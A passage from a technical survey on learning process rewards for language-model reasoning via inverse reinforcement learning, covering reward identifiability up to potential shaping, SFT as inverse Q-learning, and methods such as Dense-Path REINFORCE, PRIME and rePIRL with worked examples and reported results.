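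Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes the wrong rule still learns an acceptable reward exactly when the expert behaves as that rule would predict for some reward equivalent to the true one. If "equivalent" means ranking all policies in the same order, a wrong temperature does no harm in text. An expert with twice the assumed temperature behaves like one with the assumed temperature and rewards half as large, and halving every reward leaves the ranking unchanged. The ten wordings do cause harm, because no equivalent reward would turn a preference for A into a preference for B.

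A wrong temperature does matter if the learned reward is added to another one. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) suggest combining a learned reward with a penalty on long reasoning, so that a policy becomes concise without becoming less accurate. The right size for the penalty depends on the scale of the learned reward, which depends on the temperature.

When the expert is itself a language model, its behaviour may depart from the maximum-entropy model in a predictable way. If its developers trained it with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting from a reference model, the ideal result of that training is

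$$\pi_E(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The log-probability of a trace then includes $\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which reflects the reference model's phrasing tendencies. A method that does not account for this term will include those tendencies in the learned reward.

Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be free of such errors, except perhaps in narrow domains. They also point out that the errors matter less if the reward is only a means of imitating the expert. A reward model for reasoning must do more than support imitation, since it has to score traces that no expert wrote.

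### What the demonstrations have to contain

Most datasets pool the work of many writers, and the standard methods fit one reward to all of it. Suppose one teacher writes the full solution to the pen problem nine times in ten and the terse one otherwise, while a second teacher does the reverse. Each solution makes up half of the pooled data, so the learned reward scores them equally, although each teacher prefers one by $\log 9$, or about 2.2 points. This does little harm because both solutions are correct, but pooling is worse if the writers differ in reliability. If one writer in three always makes the digit error and the others never do, the pooled reward scores the error only $\log 2$, or 0.69 points, below the correct solution. Wu and colleagues describe their assumptions about the expert as minimal, but they too assume that a single reward function underlies the expert's traces.

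The demonstrations must also cover the situations in which the reward will be used. After "24 − 9 = 13", a policy might continue with "Answer: 13" or with "Check: 13 + 9 = 22, so that is wrong." An expert who subtracts correctly never reaches this point, so the demonstrations do not show which continuation is better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this result for a strictly optimal expert. In states the expert never visits, the reward can take almost any values that do not make leaving the expert's path worthwhile.

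Generalizing to new problems is even harder. Skalse and colleagues point out that if the states a policy can reach in use are very different from those in training, the learned reward there depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, meaning the kind of function it tends to fit. In text this happens with every new problem, because each state includes the prompt, so two problems have no states in common. The theory offers no guarantee for problems outside the demonstrations, and only experiments can show how well a reward generalizes.

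The method also assumes that the written steps are the ones that led to the answer. A person might count pens on their fingers, arrive at 15, and then write two equations because the teacher expects them. Published proofs usually leave out the failed attempts. A reward learned from such texts is fitted to the tidy account, so it would give a low score to a trace that begins with "4 + 6", states that this adds boxes to pens, and starts again. Yet a policy that cannot find the right method at once may need to do that. DeepSeek-AI had a related concern when it skipped demonstrations for R1-Zero. Traces from reasoning models are less affected because the model generates its answer with the reasoning as input, though some of that reasoning may not affect the answer.

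### What the reward model has to be able to express

The method assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward. In text, a state contains everything written so far, so any judgment of the whole trace can be expressed as a reward on its last token. The model's inputs and size still limit which rewards it can represent. For example, a reward based only on the number of steps and the number of false equations cannot penalize "4 + 6 = 10" for answering the wrong question, because the equation is true.

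A more flexible reward model avoids this problem, but if the reward is unrestricted, IRL has the same optimum as SFT. The restrictions need to allow the true reward but exclude one that merely memorizes the demonstrations.

### Potential shaping

Now suppose that every assumption holds and the learner has unlimited demonstrations. Many different rewards still fit them. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that potential shaping, which AIRL uses in its $h$ terms, never affects which policies are best. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, the shaped reward is

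$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), potential-based shaping changes the total reward only by $\Phi$ at the end minus $\Phi$ at the start, because the potentials at intermediate states cancel. Similarly, if a hiker is paid for every metre climbed and charged the same amount for every metre descended, the total depends only on where the hiker starts and finishes. Fu and colleagues say that, without knowledge of how the environment behaves, potential-based shaping is the only class of reward changes guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

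Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited demonstrations from a noisy expert, either Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy, determine the reward up to potential shaping and one other change. That other change shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action whose result is random. Appending a token has only one possible outcome, so for text only potential shaping remains.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give an explicit formula for the second kind of expert. For any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward produces the observed policy $\pi_E$ and has $v$ as its value function, meaning the best expected return from each state, including the entropy bonus. When transitions are deterministic, that reward is

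$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_E(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, v(s').$$

The observed policy does not constrain $v$. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of separating immediate rewards from future ones. An expert may choose a step because it is good in itself or because of what it makes possible later, and the choice looks the same in both cases.

### The proof for text

Skalse and colleagues work with infinite trajectories and a discount factor below 1, whereas reasoning traces end and their rewards are usually undiscounted. Cao and colleagues show that the reward remains ambiguous over finite horizons. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) state in *Beyond Imitation* that the maximum-entropy reward for text is also unique only up to potential shaping.

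Fix a prompt $x$. Assume that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known temperature $\alpha$ and that the learner knows the probability of every complete trace. Let $R(y) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t)$ be the total reward of trace $y$. Since $\pi_E(y \mid x) = e^{R(y)/\alpha}/Z(x)$,

$$R(y) = \alpha \log \pi_E(y \mid x) + \alpha \log Z(x).$$

The last term is unknown but the same for every trace, so behaviour determines each trace's total reward up to one constant per prompt.

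The token rewards are another matter. Choose any potential that is zero at the prompt and at every complete trace, and add its changes to the token rewards. The sum along any complete trace telescopes,

$$R'(y) = R(y) + \sum_t \big[\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = R(y),$$

so every trace keeps its total and the expert's behaviour is unchanged.

These are also the only alternatives, apart from the constant. Suppose that $r$ and $r'$ produce the same behaviour, so that the totals of every trace differ by the same amount $c$. For each prefix $s$, define $\Phi(s)$ as the sum of $r' - r$ over the tokens from the prompt to $s$. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given prefix, so this sum is well defined, and by construction

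$$r'(s_t,a_t) - r(s_t,a_t) = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

The potential is 0 at the prompt and $c$ at every complete trace, and it can take any value at any incomplete prefix in between. $\square$

The ambiguity is much larger for text than for a road map, because all routes through a junction share that junction's potential, while each text prefix has its own. The step "4 × 6 = 24" could therefore earn a positive reward after one opening sentence and a negative reward after a paraphrase of it, without changing the expert's behaviour.

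### One total divided three ways

In the earlier pen example, the expert writes the full, terse and wrong traces with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The full and wrong traces both begin with "4 × 6 = 24" and then differ. If we treat each equation as a single action, set $\alpha = 1$, and choose the constant so that the terse trace's total is 0, the full trace's total is $\log(0.7/0.2) = 1.25$ and the wrong trace's total is $\log(0.1/0.2) = -0.69$. Each row of the table splits these totals differently.

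| Division | "4 × 6 = 24" | then "24 − 9 = 15" | then "24 − 9 = 13" | Total, full trace | Total, wrong trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last step only | 0 | 1.25 | −0.69 | 1.25 | −0.69 |
| Mostly the first step | 1.00 | 0.25 | −1.69 | 1.25 | −0.69 |
| First step penalized | −2.00 | 3.25 | 1.31 | 1.25 | −0.69 |

The rows are related by potential shaping, and the potential of the prefix "4 × 6 = 24" is 0, 1 and −2 respectively. In each row, the three traces have probabilities in the ratio $e^{1.25} : e^0 : e^{-0.69}$, or 3.5 : 1 : 0.5. This again gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so no number of demonstrations could distinguish between the rows.

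Counting unknowns, as Cao and colleagues do, leads to the same conclusion. The learner must infer four rewards, one for each of the three steps in the table and one for the terse solution. The expert's behaviour provides two independent numbers, the probability of starting with "4 × 6 = 24" (0.8) and the probability of continuing with 15 (0.875). Two degrees of freedom remain, the constant for the prompt and the potential of the shared prefix.

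When a policy is trained on complete traces, all the rows give the same average update, because shaping changes the sum of rewards from a given step onwards by an amount that depends only on the prefix. Li, Vu and colleagues make the same point about the token rewards they use. But single updates can differ a lot. With the last row, a sampled "24 − 9 = 13" earns 1.31, so without a baseline the update makes this false equation more likely. The larger reward for "24 − 9 = 15" prevails only over many samples. Depending on the potential, shaping can speed up training by giving useful feedback early, or slow it down. The equivalence also depends on adding up the rewards without a discount. Training that discounts later tokens or uses only the next step's reward can produce different policies from different rows.

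The rows are not equivalent for finding mistakes. A program that flags the lowest-scoring step in the wrong trace would pick the false equation in the first two rows but the correct multiplication in the last.

Demonstrations do not determine the constant added to the reward for each prompt, so scores for different problems cannot be compared. A rule such as "accept any solution that scores above 2" therefore has no basis in the demonstrations. Reranking and GRPO are unaffected because they only compare traces for the same problem.

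### What behaviour does reveal about a step

Behaviour does determine one score for each step, namely the log-probability that the expert takes it. With a temperature of 1, this is also the step's advantage under the entropy-regularized objective, and potential shaping doesn't change it. In the example, "4 × 6 = 24" scores $\log 0.8 = -0.22$. After that step, "24 − 9 = 15" scores −0.13 and "24 − 9 = 13" scores −2.08, so the lowest score correctly identifies the false equation.

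But as with whole traces, correct work that the expert rarely writes gets a low score. The terse solution scores −1.61, closer to the false equation than to either of the other correct steps. In Cao and colleagues' formula, using the log-probability as the reward amounts to setting $v$ to zero everywhere. They interpret this as a tacit assumption, common to many IRL methods, that the expert is myopic, meaning that it cares only about the immediate reward. This assumption fails for a mathematician who introduces an unusual substitution because it will simplify later steps.

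Even with more data, a learner must still choose among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one of these rewards by a least-squares criterion and proves finite-sample guarantees for estimating it. With enough demonstrations, a learner can estimate that reward accurately, but the criterion is a convention, and the expert's own reward may be a different one that also fits.

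### Data that would settle the question

Skalse and colleagues prove similar results for other kinds of data. The table lists what each kind leaves undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. It omits ambiguities that do not arise in text and rewards for unreachable states.

| Data | What remains open |
|---|---|
| Behaviour of a strictly optimal expert | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
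| Behaviour of a noisy expert | Potential shaping |
| The exact total reward of every complete trace | Potential shaping with $\Phi = 0$ at the start |
| Noisy comparisons of complete traces | Potential shaping with the same $\Phi$ at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of traces | Nothing |

A perfectly reliable expert reveals less than a noisy one. If the expert always wrote the full solution to the pen problem, its behaviour would show that this trace has the highest total, but not by how much. How often a noisy expert makes each mistake shows how bad that mistake is, provided the noise has the assumed form.

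The rows on complete traces also apply to methods that do not use demonstrations. Preference labels on whole solutions leave the same freedom to move credit between steps, and so would a perfect numerical grade for every solution. Comparisons of fragments remove this freedom because they include single steps on their own. But the judge must rate each fragment for what it contains and ignore where it might lead, which may be hard for a person comparing two half-finished derivations. Labels that mark individual steps as sound or unsound avoid this difficulty but have the drawback described earlier.

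Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can be enough to identify the reward if the learner observes two experts who share that reward but whose environments respond differently enough to their actions, or who discount the future at sufficiently different known rates. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this fails when one potential for each environment can make the two shaped rewards identical. Text offers little variation of this kind, because appending a token has the same result for every writer and nobody knows the rate at which a writer discounts later tokens.

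A reward that does not change over time can be identified from a limited number of steps only if some fixed number of steps could lead to any state. Text does not meet this condition either, because a prefix of ten tokens can occur only after ten tokens.

### Whether AIRL's guarantee applies to text

AIRL's guarantee of recovering the true reward requires state-only rewards and an environment that links all of its states. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. Cao and colleagues found Fu and colleagues' statement of this condition imprecise about the role of actions. In their corrected version for deterministic environments, behaviour determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all the states are linked.

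Text fails this test because each prefix has only one predecessor, the same text without its last token. A prefix is therefore linked only to the other continuations of that predecessor, as "4 × 6 = 24" is linked to "4 × 6 = 26" because both extend "4 × 6 =". The chains never leave these small groups. If we add 5 points to the reward for the state "4 × 6 = 24" and subtract 5 from every state that extends it by one token, including the one where the text ends, every trace keeps the same total. Any trace that passes through the first state also passes through exactly one of the others, so the two changes cancel.

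Restricting the reward to depend only on the state also rules nothing out for text. The state includes the last token, so a state-only reward can express anything that a token reward can. In a maze, by contrast, the reward for standing on a square cannot depend on the last move. Fu and colleagues' successful tests used environments that satisfy the condition. In one, with 16 states and random transitions, a state-only AIRL reward matched the true reward, while a version that could also depend on the action learned a shaped reward.

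Losing the guarantee matters less for retraining than it would for a robot, whose environment can change. A new policy trained on the complete sums for the same prompts would still reach the right behaviour, but this doesn't ensure that the scores of individual steps are correct.

### Structure as a source of step scores

Without step labels, the form of the reward model has to determine how each total is divided among the steps. If every true equation gets the same score and every false one gets another, whatever the problem, the three totals determine every step's score. The full trace has two true equations, the terse one has one, and the wrong one has a true and a false equation. The full trace scores 1.25 more than the terse one, so a true equation must score 1.25. The wrong trace scores 0.69 less than the terse one, so a false equation must score −0.69.

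A different restriction gives a different reward from the same demonstrations. Suppose instead that every step gets the same score whether or not it is true, and that a wrong final answer carries a separate penalty. Then each step must score 1.25 and the penalty must be 1.95. This reward also fits the expert perfectly, but it gives 1.25 to the step "4 × 6 = 26", which does not appear in the demonstrations and which scores −0.69 under the first restriction.

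Demonstrations on more problems can help to choose between such hypotheses. If the expert often writes long solutions to some problems and short ones to others, a fixed bonus for every step will fit badly, and a reward model that must apply the same rule to every problem would have to drop the bonus. Applying one rule across problems can therefore supply step-level information that no single problem contains. But a large neural network doesn't have to apply the same rule everywhere. It can fit the totals in many ways, and which one results depends on its architecture, its training and what it has already learned about arithmetic from text.

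## Rewards read off a fine-tuned model

Expert behaviour determines one score per step, the log-probability that the expert takes it, and SFT trains a language model to estimate that number for every token. Li, Vu and colleagues argue in *Beyond Imitation* that SFT therefore already performs IRL, and that developers can compute a token-level reward from the finished model without training a critic. If they are right, most developers already train a model that can score steps.

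### Logits as Q-values

The argument starts from the soft Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for token $a$ in state $s$ plus the best return available afterwards, including the entropy bonus. With a temperature of 1 and no discount,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)},$$

and the best policy is $\pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$.

A language model computes its probabilities in the same form. Its last layer outputs a number for every token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each by their sum. The logits can therefore stand in for the Q-values of a policy that is optimal for some reward. Rearranging the first equation recovers that reward:

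$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s').$$

*IQ-Learn* (2021) introduced this inversion to do IRL without an inner reinforcement learning loop. It proved that, for a fixed policy, each soft Q-function corresponds to exactly one reward, so a learner can search over Q-functions alone. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues applied the token-level view to language models in *From r to Q\**, which interprets a language model as a Q-function.

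However, adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) therefore equates logits with Q-values only up to a constant for each state, and this constant changes the rewards. Suppose a model has learned the expert's probabilities for the pen problem, with each equation as one action. It writes "4 × 6 = 24" first with probability 0.8, then continues correctly with probability 0.875. The two rows below use the same logits, except that the second adds 3 to both logits after the first equation. The terse solution, which is the less likely opening, has a logit of 0 in both rows.

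| Logits for 15 and 13 | Probability of 15 | Reward, "4 × 6 = 24" | Reward, "24 − 9 = 15" | Reward, "24 − 9 = 13" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.95 and 0 | 0.875 | −0.69 | 1.95 | 0 |
| 4.95 and 3 | 0.875 | −3.69 | 4.95 | 3 |

The constant is a potential, and the SFT loss does not constrain it. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* makes a similar argument for policies that generate actions by gradually removing noise. Such a policy learns the gradient of the expert's soft Q-function, which again leaves a constant undetermined in each state.

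### SFT as inverse Q-learning

For text, Li, Vu and colleagues write IQ-Learn's objective as

$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_0)\big].$$

Each term in the sum is an implied reward, so the first expectation is the expert's expected total reward. $V(s_0)$ is the best entropy-regularized return from the prompt, which equals $\log Z$. The objective is therefore the same maximum-entropy likelihood, written in terms of $Q$.

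Adding and subtracting $V(s_t)$ inside the sum makes the values telescope:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_{t+1})\big) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \big(Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)\big) + V(s_0) - V(s_H).$$

The bracket on the right is $\log \pi_Q(a_t \mid s_t)$, so the sum is the log-probability of the whole trace. The last value, $V(s_H)$, is zero because the text has ended. $V(s_0)$ cancels against the last term of the objective, leaving

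$$J(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_E}\big[\log \pi_Q(y \mid x)\big],$$

which is the SFT objective, apart from the division by length. $\square$

The proof requires deterministic transitions, no discounting and no penalty on the reward. Text generation has deterministic transitions, and whether to discount is a choice. The third condition limits the result, because maximum-entropy IRL with an unrestricted reward has the same optimum as SFT. The equivalence, though correct, therefore covers the case in which IRL adds nothing to imitation.

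The algebra also permits other readings. *GFT* (2026) uses importance sampling to rewrite the same gradient as reinforcement learning with a sparse reward:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y^E}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^E \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y^E}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\frac{\mathbb{1}(y = y^E)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big].$$

Here, only an exact copy of the demonstration receives a reward. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead derives SFT from matching the expert's distribution over whole traces. Since all of these derivations describe the same updates, the derivation alone can't establish that SFT has learned a useful score for each token.

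Another theorem by Li, Vu and colleagues bounds the error in the reward by the error in the policy. It assumes a strongly convex penalty on the reward, whereas the equivalence with SFT does not. The proof also requires the penalty's gradient to be zero at the reference reward. A strongly convex penalty has zero gradient at only one reward, which doesn't depend on the expert. If the penalty is the sum of squared rewards, for example, the reference reward must be zero everywhere. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the reward from SFT is close to the expert's.

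### Penalizing the implied reward

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the penalty. Their version of IQ-Learn minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi_E}\Big[-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(\log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s')\big)^2\Big].$$

The first term is the SFT loss and the second squares the implied reward, so setting $\lambda = 0$ gives SFT. Because the second term includes $V$, the constants in the logits now affect the loss, and training favours constants that keep the rewards small along the demonstrations. The loss uses only expert text. On the smallest model, an update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for SFT.

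Wulfmeier and colleagues fine-tuned models of 250 million to 3 billion parameters on summarization, translation and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Their method did slightly better than SFT and produced more varied text. To check whether the implied rewards were informative, they added up the rewards for each sampled answer and computed the rank correlation between these totals and a measure of answer quality. For this check they used an online version of the method, which mixes some of the model's own samples into the training data.

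| Task | Measure of quality | SFT reward | Online IQ-Learn reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Word overlap with a reference (ROUGE-1) | −0.05 | 0.64 |
| Translation | Phrase overlap with a reference (BLEU) | −0.05 | 0.43 |
| GSM8K | Correct answer, with a calculator | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| GSM8K | Correct answer, without a calculator | 0.04 | 0.17 |

The reward from plain SFT was almost uncorrelated with quality on every task. The test may be somewhat unfair to it, because the correlations were computed across a whole validation set. SFT determines the reward only up to a constant for each prompt, and those constants could outweigh the differences between answers. The reward might have done better at ranking several answers to the same problem. Even the penalized reward correlated only weakly with mathematical correctness. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest that this is because accuracy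 on GSM8K depends only on the final number, not on the rest of the trace.

Cai, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment*, restrict the reward with a prior distribution. Their method, AVA, adds two output layers to a language model, one for Q-values and one for the mean and standard deviation of each token's reward. For demonstrations, the objective has three terms. The first is the SFT likelihood, and the second penalises reward distributions far from the prior. The third favours Q-values whose discounted difference between consecutive tokens, $Q(s_t,a_t) - \gamma Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$, is probable under the predicted reward distribution.

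AVA can also learn from preference pairs by raising the likelihood of the chosen text and lowering that of the rejected text. Cai, Yuan and colleagues report that it outperforms DPO and Sun and van der Schaar's method when it trains the policy directly. They aim for helpful and harmless text in general, so their results provide little evidence of how well AVA would score a derivation.

### Dense-Path REINFORCE

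Li, Vu and colleagues avoid estimating $V$ altogether. Rearranging the soft Q-function gives

$$\log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a_t \mid s_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

so the log-probability is itself a potential-shaped version of the reward and has the same best policy. It also doesn't depend on the arbitrary constants in the logits. But log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token can only lower the total, and a policy trained on them learns to stop early. Li, Vu and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through SFT:

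$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{half}}(a \mid s).$$

A token gets a positive reward if the second half of SFT made it more likely.

The Dense-Path REINFORCE algorithm starts the policy from the finished SFT model and freezes copies of that model and the checkpoint. The policy generates one response per prompt, and the frozen models score each token. The return $G_t$ is the undiscounted sum of the scores from token $t$ to the end of the response, and the update follows $G_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. The algorithm needs no verifier, preference labels or learned critic.

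They trained four pretrained models on 100,000 demonstrations from Open-Orca, a public dataset that includes responses written by language models, and reused the prompts for reinforcement learning. GPT-4o compared the responses after reinforcement learning with those of the SFT model on three sets of instruction-following prompts (AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and LIMA). The table averages the three win rates, counting ties as half a win, so 50% means no improvement over SFT.

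| Model | Full method | Same reward, paid only at the end | Without the checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 61.9% | 59.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.4% | 54.8% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 60.3% | 47.9% | 42.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.1% | 62.7% | 49.2% |

On MT-Bench, which scores conversations from 1 to 10, the full method scored 0.22 to 0.46 points higher than SFT. It also did better than SPIN, a self-play method that uses the same kind of data, in most of these comparisons.

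Li, Vu and colleagues attribute the difference between the first two columns to better credit assignment. But the two reward schemes produce the same update in expectation. When the whole reward arrives at the end, each token's return also includes the rewards of earlier tokens, which the current token can't affect. Those earlier rewards add noise but average out. The dense version may therefore help by making updates less noisy (particularly for Mistral), even though it contains no more information about the response.

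None of the benchmarks tests mathematics. The paper's one mathematical example is a solution to a word problem about overtime pay, with a multiplier changed from 1.2 to 2.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while most other tokens kept similar scores. This is encouraging, but one edited solution can't show how often the reward detects errors that a policy makes itself.

### Where the improvement comes from

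With the usual entropy bonus, reinforcing a model with its own log-probabilities would return the same model. As in the maximum-entropy model, the best policy under this objective is the distribution that the reward defines, and when the reward is $\log \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$, that distribution is $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ itself. Any improvement has to come from changing the objective.

Without the entropy bonus, the best policy always writes the most probable trace. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) read a reward off a model's logits, as above, and compare the original model with a policy that maximizes this reward without an entropy bonus. They prove that the original model falls short of the expert by at most the order of $H^2\varepsilon$ and the new policy by at most the order of $H\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the length of the response and $\varepsilon$ is the largest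 error in the model's log-probability for any token.

Intuitively, a model sampling token by token can make a mistake at any of $H$ steps and lose up to $H$ points of later reward each time. The errors in a trace's total log-probability add up to at most $H\varepsilon$, which limits how badly the reward can misrank two traces. But these are upper bounds, so the smaller one does not guarantee a better policy. Also, $\varepsilon$ bounds the error for every token in every state, including states far from any demonstration, where the error could be large.

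The improvement is easier to see when imitation is perfect. In the pen problem, the expert writes the full trace 70% of the time. With the reward for the terse trace set to zero, the expert's average reward is 0.81, while a policy that always writes the full trace gets 1.25. The policy improves on the expert by removing random mistakes, which is legitimate if the mistakes really are random. If the most common trace contains a systematic error, the policy will always make that error. Li, Xu and colleagues also show that a second round of the procedure brings no further improvement, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward that would be read off it.

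They tested the idea on mathematics, using a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reward a policy that started from the same model. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on the 2024 competition problems to 10.7 on Minerva. They describe these results as initial and compare the trained policy only with the base model. A useful additional comparison would have been choosing the most probable token at each step, which also favours high-probability text but needs no training. In their printed example, the base model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained model gives a clean solution, so some of the gain may come from staying on the problem.

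The recovered reward was less convincing for judging other models' answers in mathematics. Li, Xu and colleagues used the reward recovered from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to pick the better of two responses on RM-Bench, a test set for reward models. It averaged 70.2%, compared with 70.1% for the best trained reward model they tested. On the mathematics pairs it scored 56.7%, where guessing would get 50%. Asking the same model directly whether an answer was correct scored 58.5%.

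Dense-Path REINFORCE also omits the entropy bonus, and its penalty for drifting has a weight of only 0.00001. But the ablation in the table suggests that these two choices are not enough. Without the checkpoint, the win rate was below 50% in 11 of the 12 comparisons, and all four MT-Bench scores were lower than SFT's. Training on the plain log-probability, which is the reward that the equivalence with IRL supports, made the models slightly worse.

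Subtracting the checkpoint changes the objective in another way. Suppose that training maximizes $\hat r$ with a penalty of weight $\beta$ for moving away from the SFT model. The best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{half}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

which continues in the direction that SFT was already moving. For example, let the halfway checkpoint write the full, terse and wrong traces with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and the finished model with 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy has probabilities 0.81, 0.16 and 0.03. The wrong trace is now rarer than in the expert's own work.

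Li, Vu and colleagues describe the reward as measuring the competence gained during SFT, which fits this account. They found that a checkpoint near the midpoint works best, because an early one gives noisy rewards and a late one is too similar to the final model to give much signal. The policy's advantage over SFT persisted when they varied the sampling temperature of both models, so the policy probably did more than learn to favour tokens that were already likely.

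This answers the objection, but it weakens the theoretical case. The checkpoint's log-probabilities do not add up to the same total for every trace, so subtracting them is not potential shaping and can change which policy is best. The paper does guarantee that a gain in the proxy reward carries over to the true reward, minus $2H$ times the largest error on any token. For responses of 1,024 tokens, an error of 0.01 already subtracts about 20 points. The extrapolation also amplifies anything else the model picked up in the second half of SFT, such as the expert's favourite phrases. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the resulting responses, but its verdicts can't separate these effects.

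### Log-ratios trained on answer labels

Dense-Path REINFORCE gets its log-ratio from two stages of ordinary SFT. Li, Zeng and colleagues, in *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data*, got theirs by contrasting expert text with the model's own. PRIME, a 2025 method by Cui and colleagues, uses the same form of reward but trains it on outcome labels and needs no demonstrations. It gives each token the reward

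$$r_\phi(s_t,a_t) = \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is a language model that serves as the reward model. The sum over a trace is a score for the whole answer, and a cross-entropy loss trains that score to predict whether the final answer is correct. The individual terms then serve as process rewards. As the policy improves, its new traces and their labels keep the reward model up to date.

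Wu and colleagues, who developed the competing method rePIRL, say that the log-ratio can serve as both a process and an outcome reward only if the outcome reward equals the total reward of the trace and each token's reward equals the change in value it causes, $V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}) = r(s_t,a_t)$. They consider the first condition especially strong. If the label records only whether the answer is right, PRIME spreads that one judgment over the tokens, and the token rewards don't reflect other qualities of a step, such as being concise.

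That matters less if the developer only wants correct answers. The first condition then holds by definition, and the second is one way to divide the total reward among the tokens, crediting each with the progress it makes towards a correct answer. But outcome labels, like demonstrations, don't determine how the total is divided, so the division depends on the reward model.

Wu and colleagues compared PRIME with reinforcement learning on outcome rewards alone, using RLOO. Like GRPO, RLOO compares several traces for the same problem. The figures are average pass@1.

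| Model and task | PRIME | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 29.9% | 31.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, coding | 25.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 39.3% | 38.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, coding | 31.1% | 35.5% |

In these runs, PRIME's method of dividing the outcome label among tokens did better than using the label directly in two cases and worse in two. Wu and colleagues mostly used default settings for the baselines, including PRIME, so careful tuning might improve its results.

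## Process rewards from weighted samples of the model's own traces

Wu and colleagues ran these comparisons to test their own method, rePIRL, which trains a separate reward model on expert traces. The token rewards therefore do not have to be log-ratios between two language models. The reward model is a copy of the base language model with an extra output layer that gives each token a score, $r_\phi(s_t,a_t)$.

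### Replacing the sum with samples

The derivation starts with a hidden label for each token, which is 1 if the token came from the expert and 0 if it came from a worse policy. Wu and colleagues assume that the probability that the label is 1 is proportional to $e^{r_\phi(s_t,a_t)}$. Multiplying these exponential terms over the tokens of a trace gives $e^{R_\phi(x,y)}$, where $R_\phi$ is the sum of the token rewards. This is the maximum-entropy model again, and fitting it involves the same normalising sum, $Z_\phi(x)$.

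To avoid computing the sum, they multiply and divide each term by the policy's probability:

$$Z_\phi(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\frac{e^{R_\phi(x,y)}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[w(y)\big], \qquad w(y) = \frac{e^{R_\phi(x,y)}}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}.$$

The sum is now an average over traces sampled from the policy. The importance weight $w(y)$ is large for traces that score well but that the policy rarely writes. The same weights correct the second average in the maximum-entropy gradient, which becomes

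$$\nabla_\phi L \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \nabla_\phi R_\phi(x,y^E_i) - \sum_j \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\, \nabla_\phi R_\phi(x,y_j).$$

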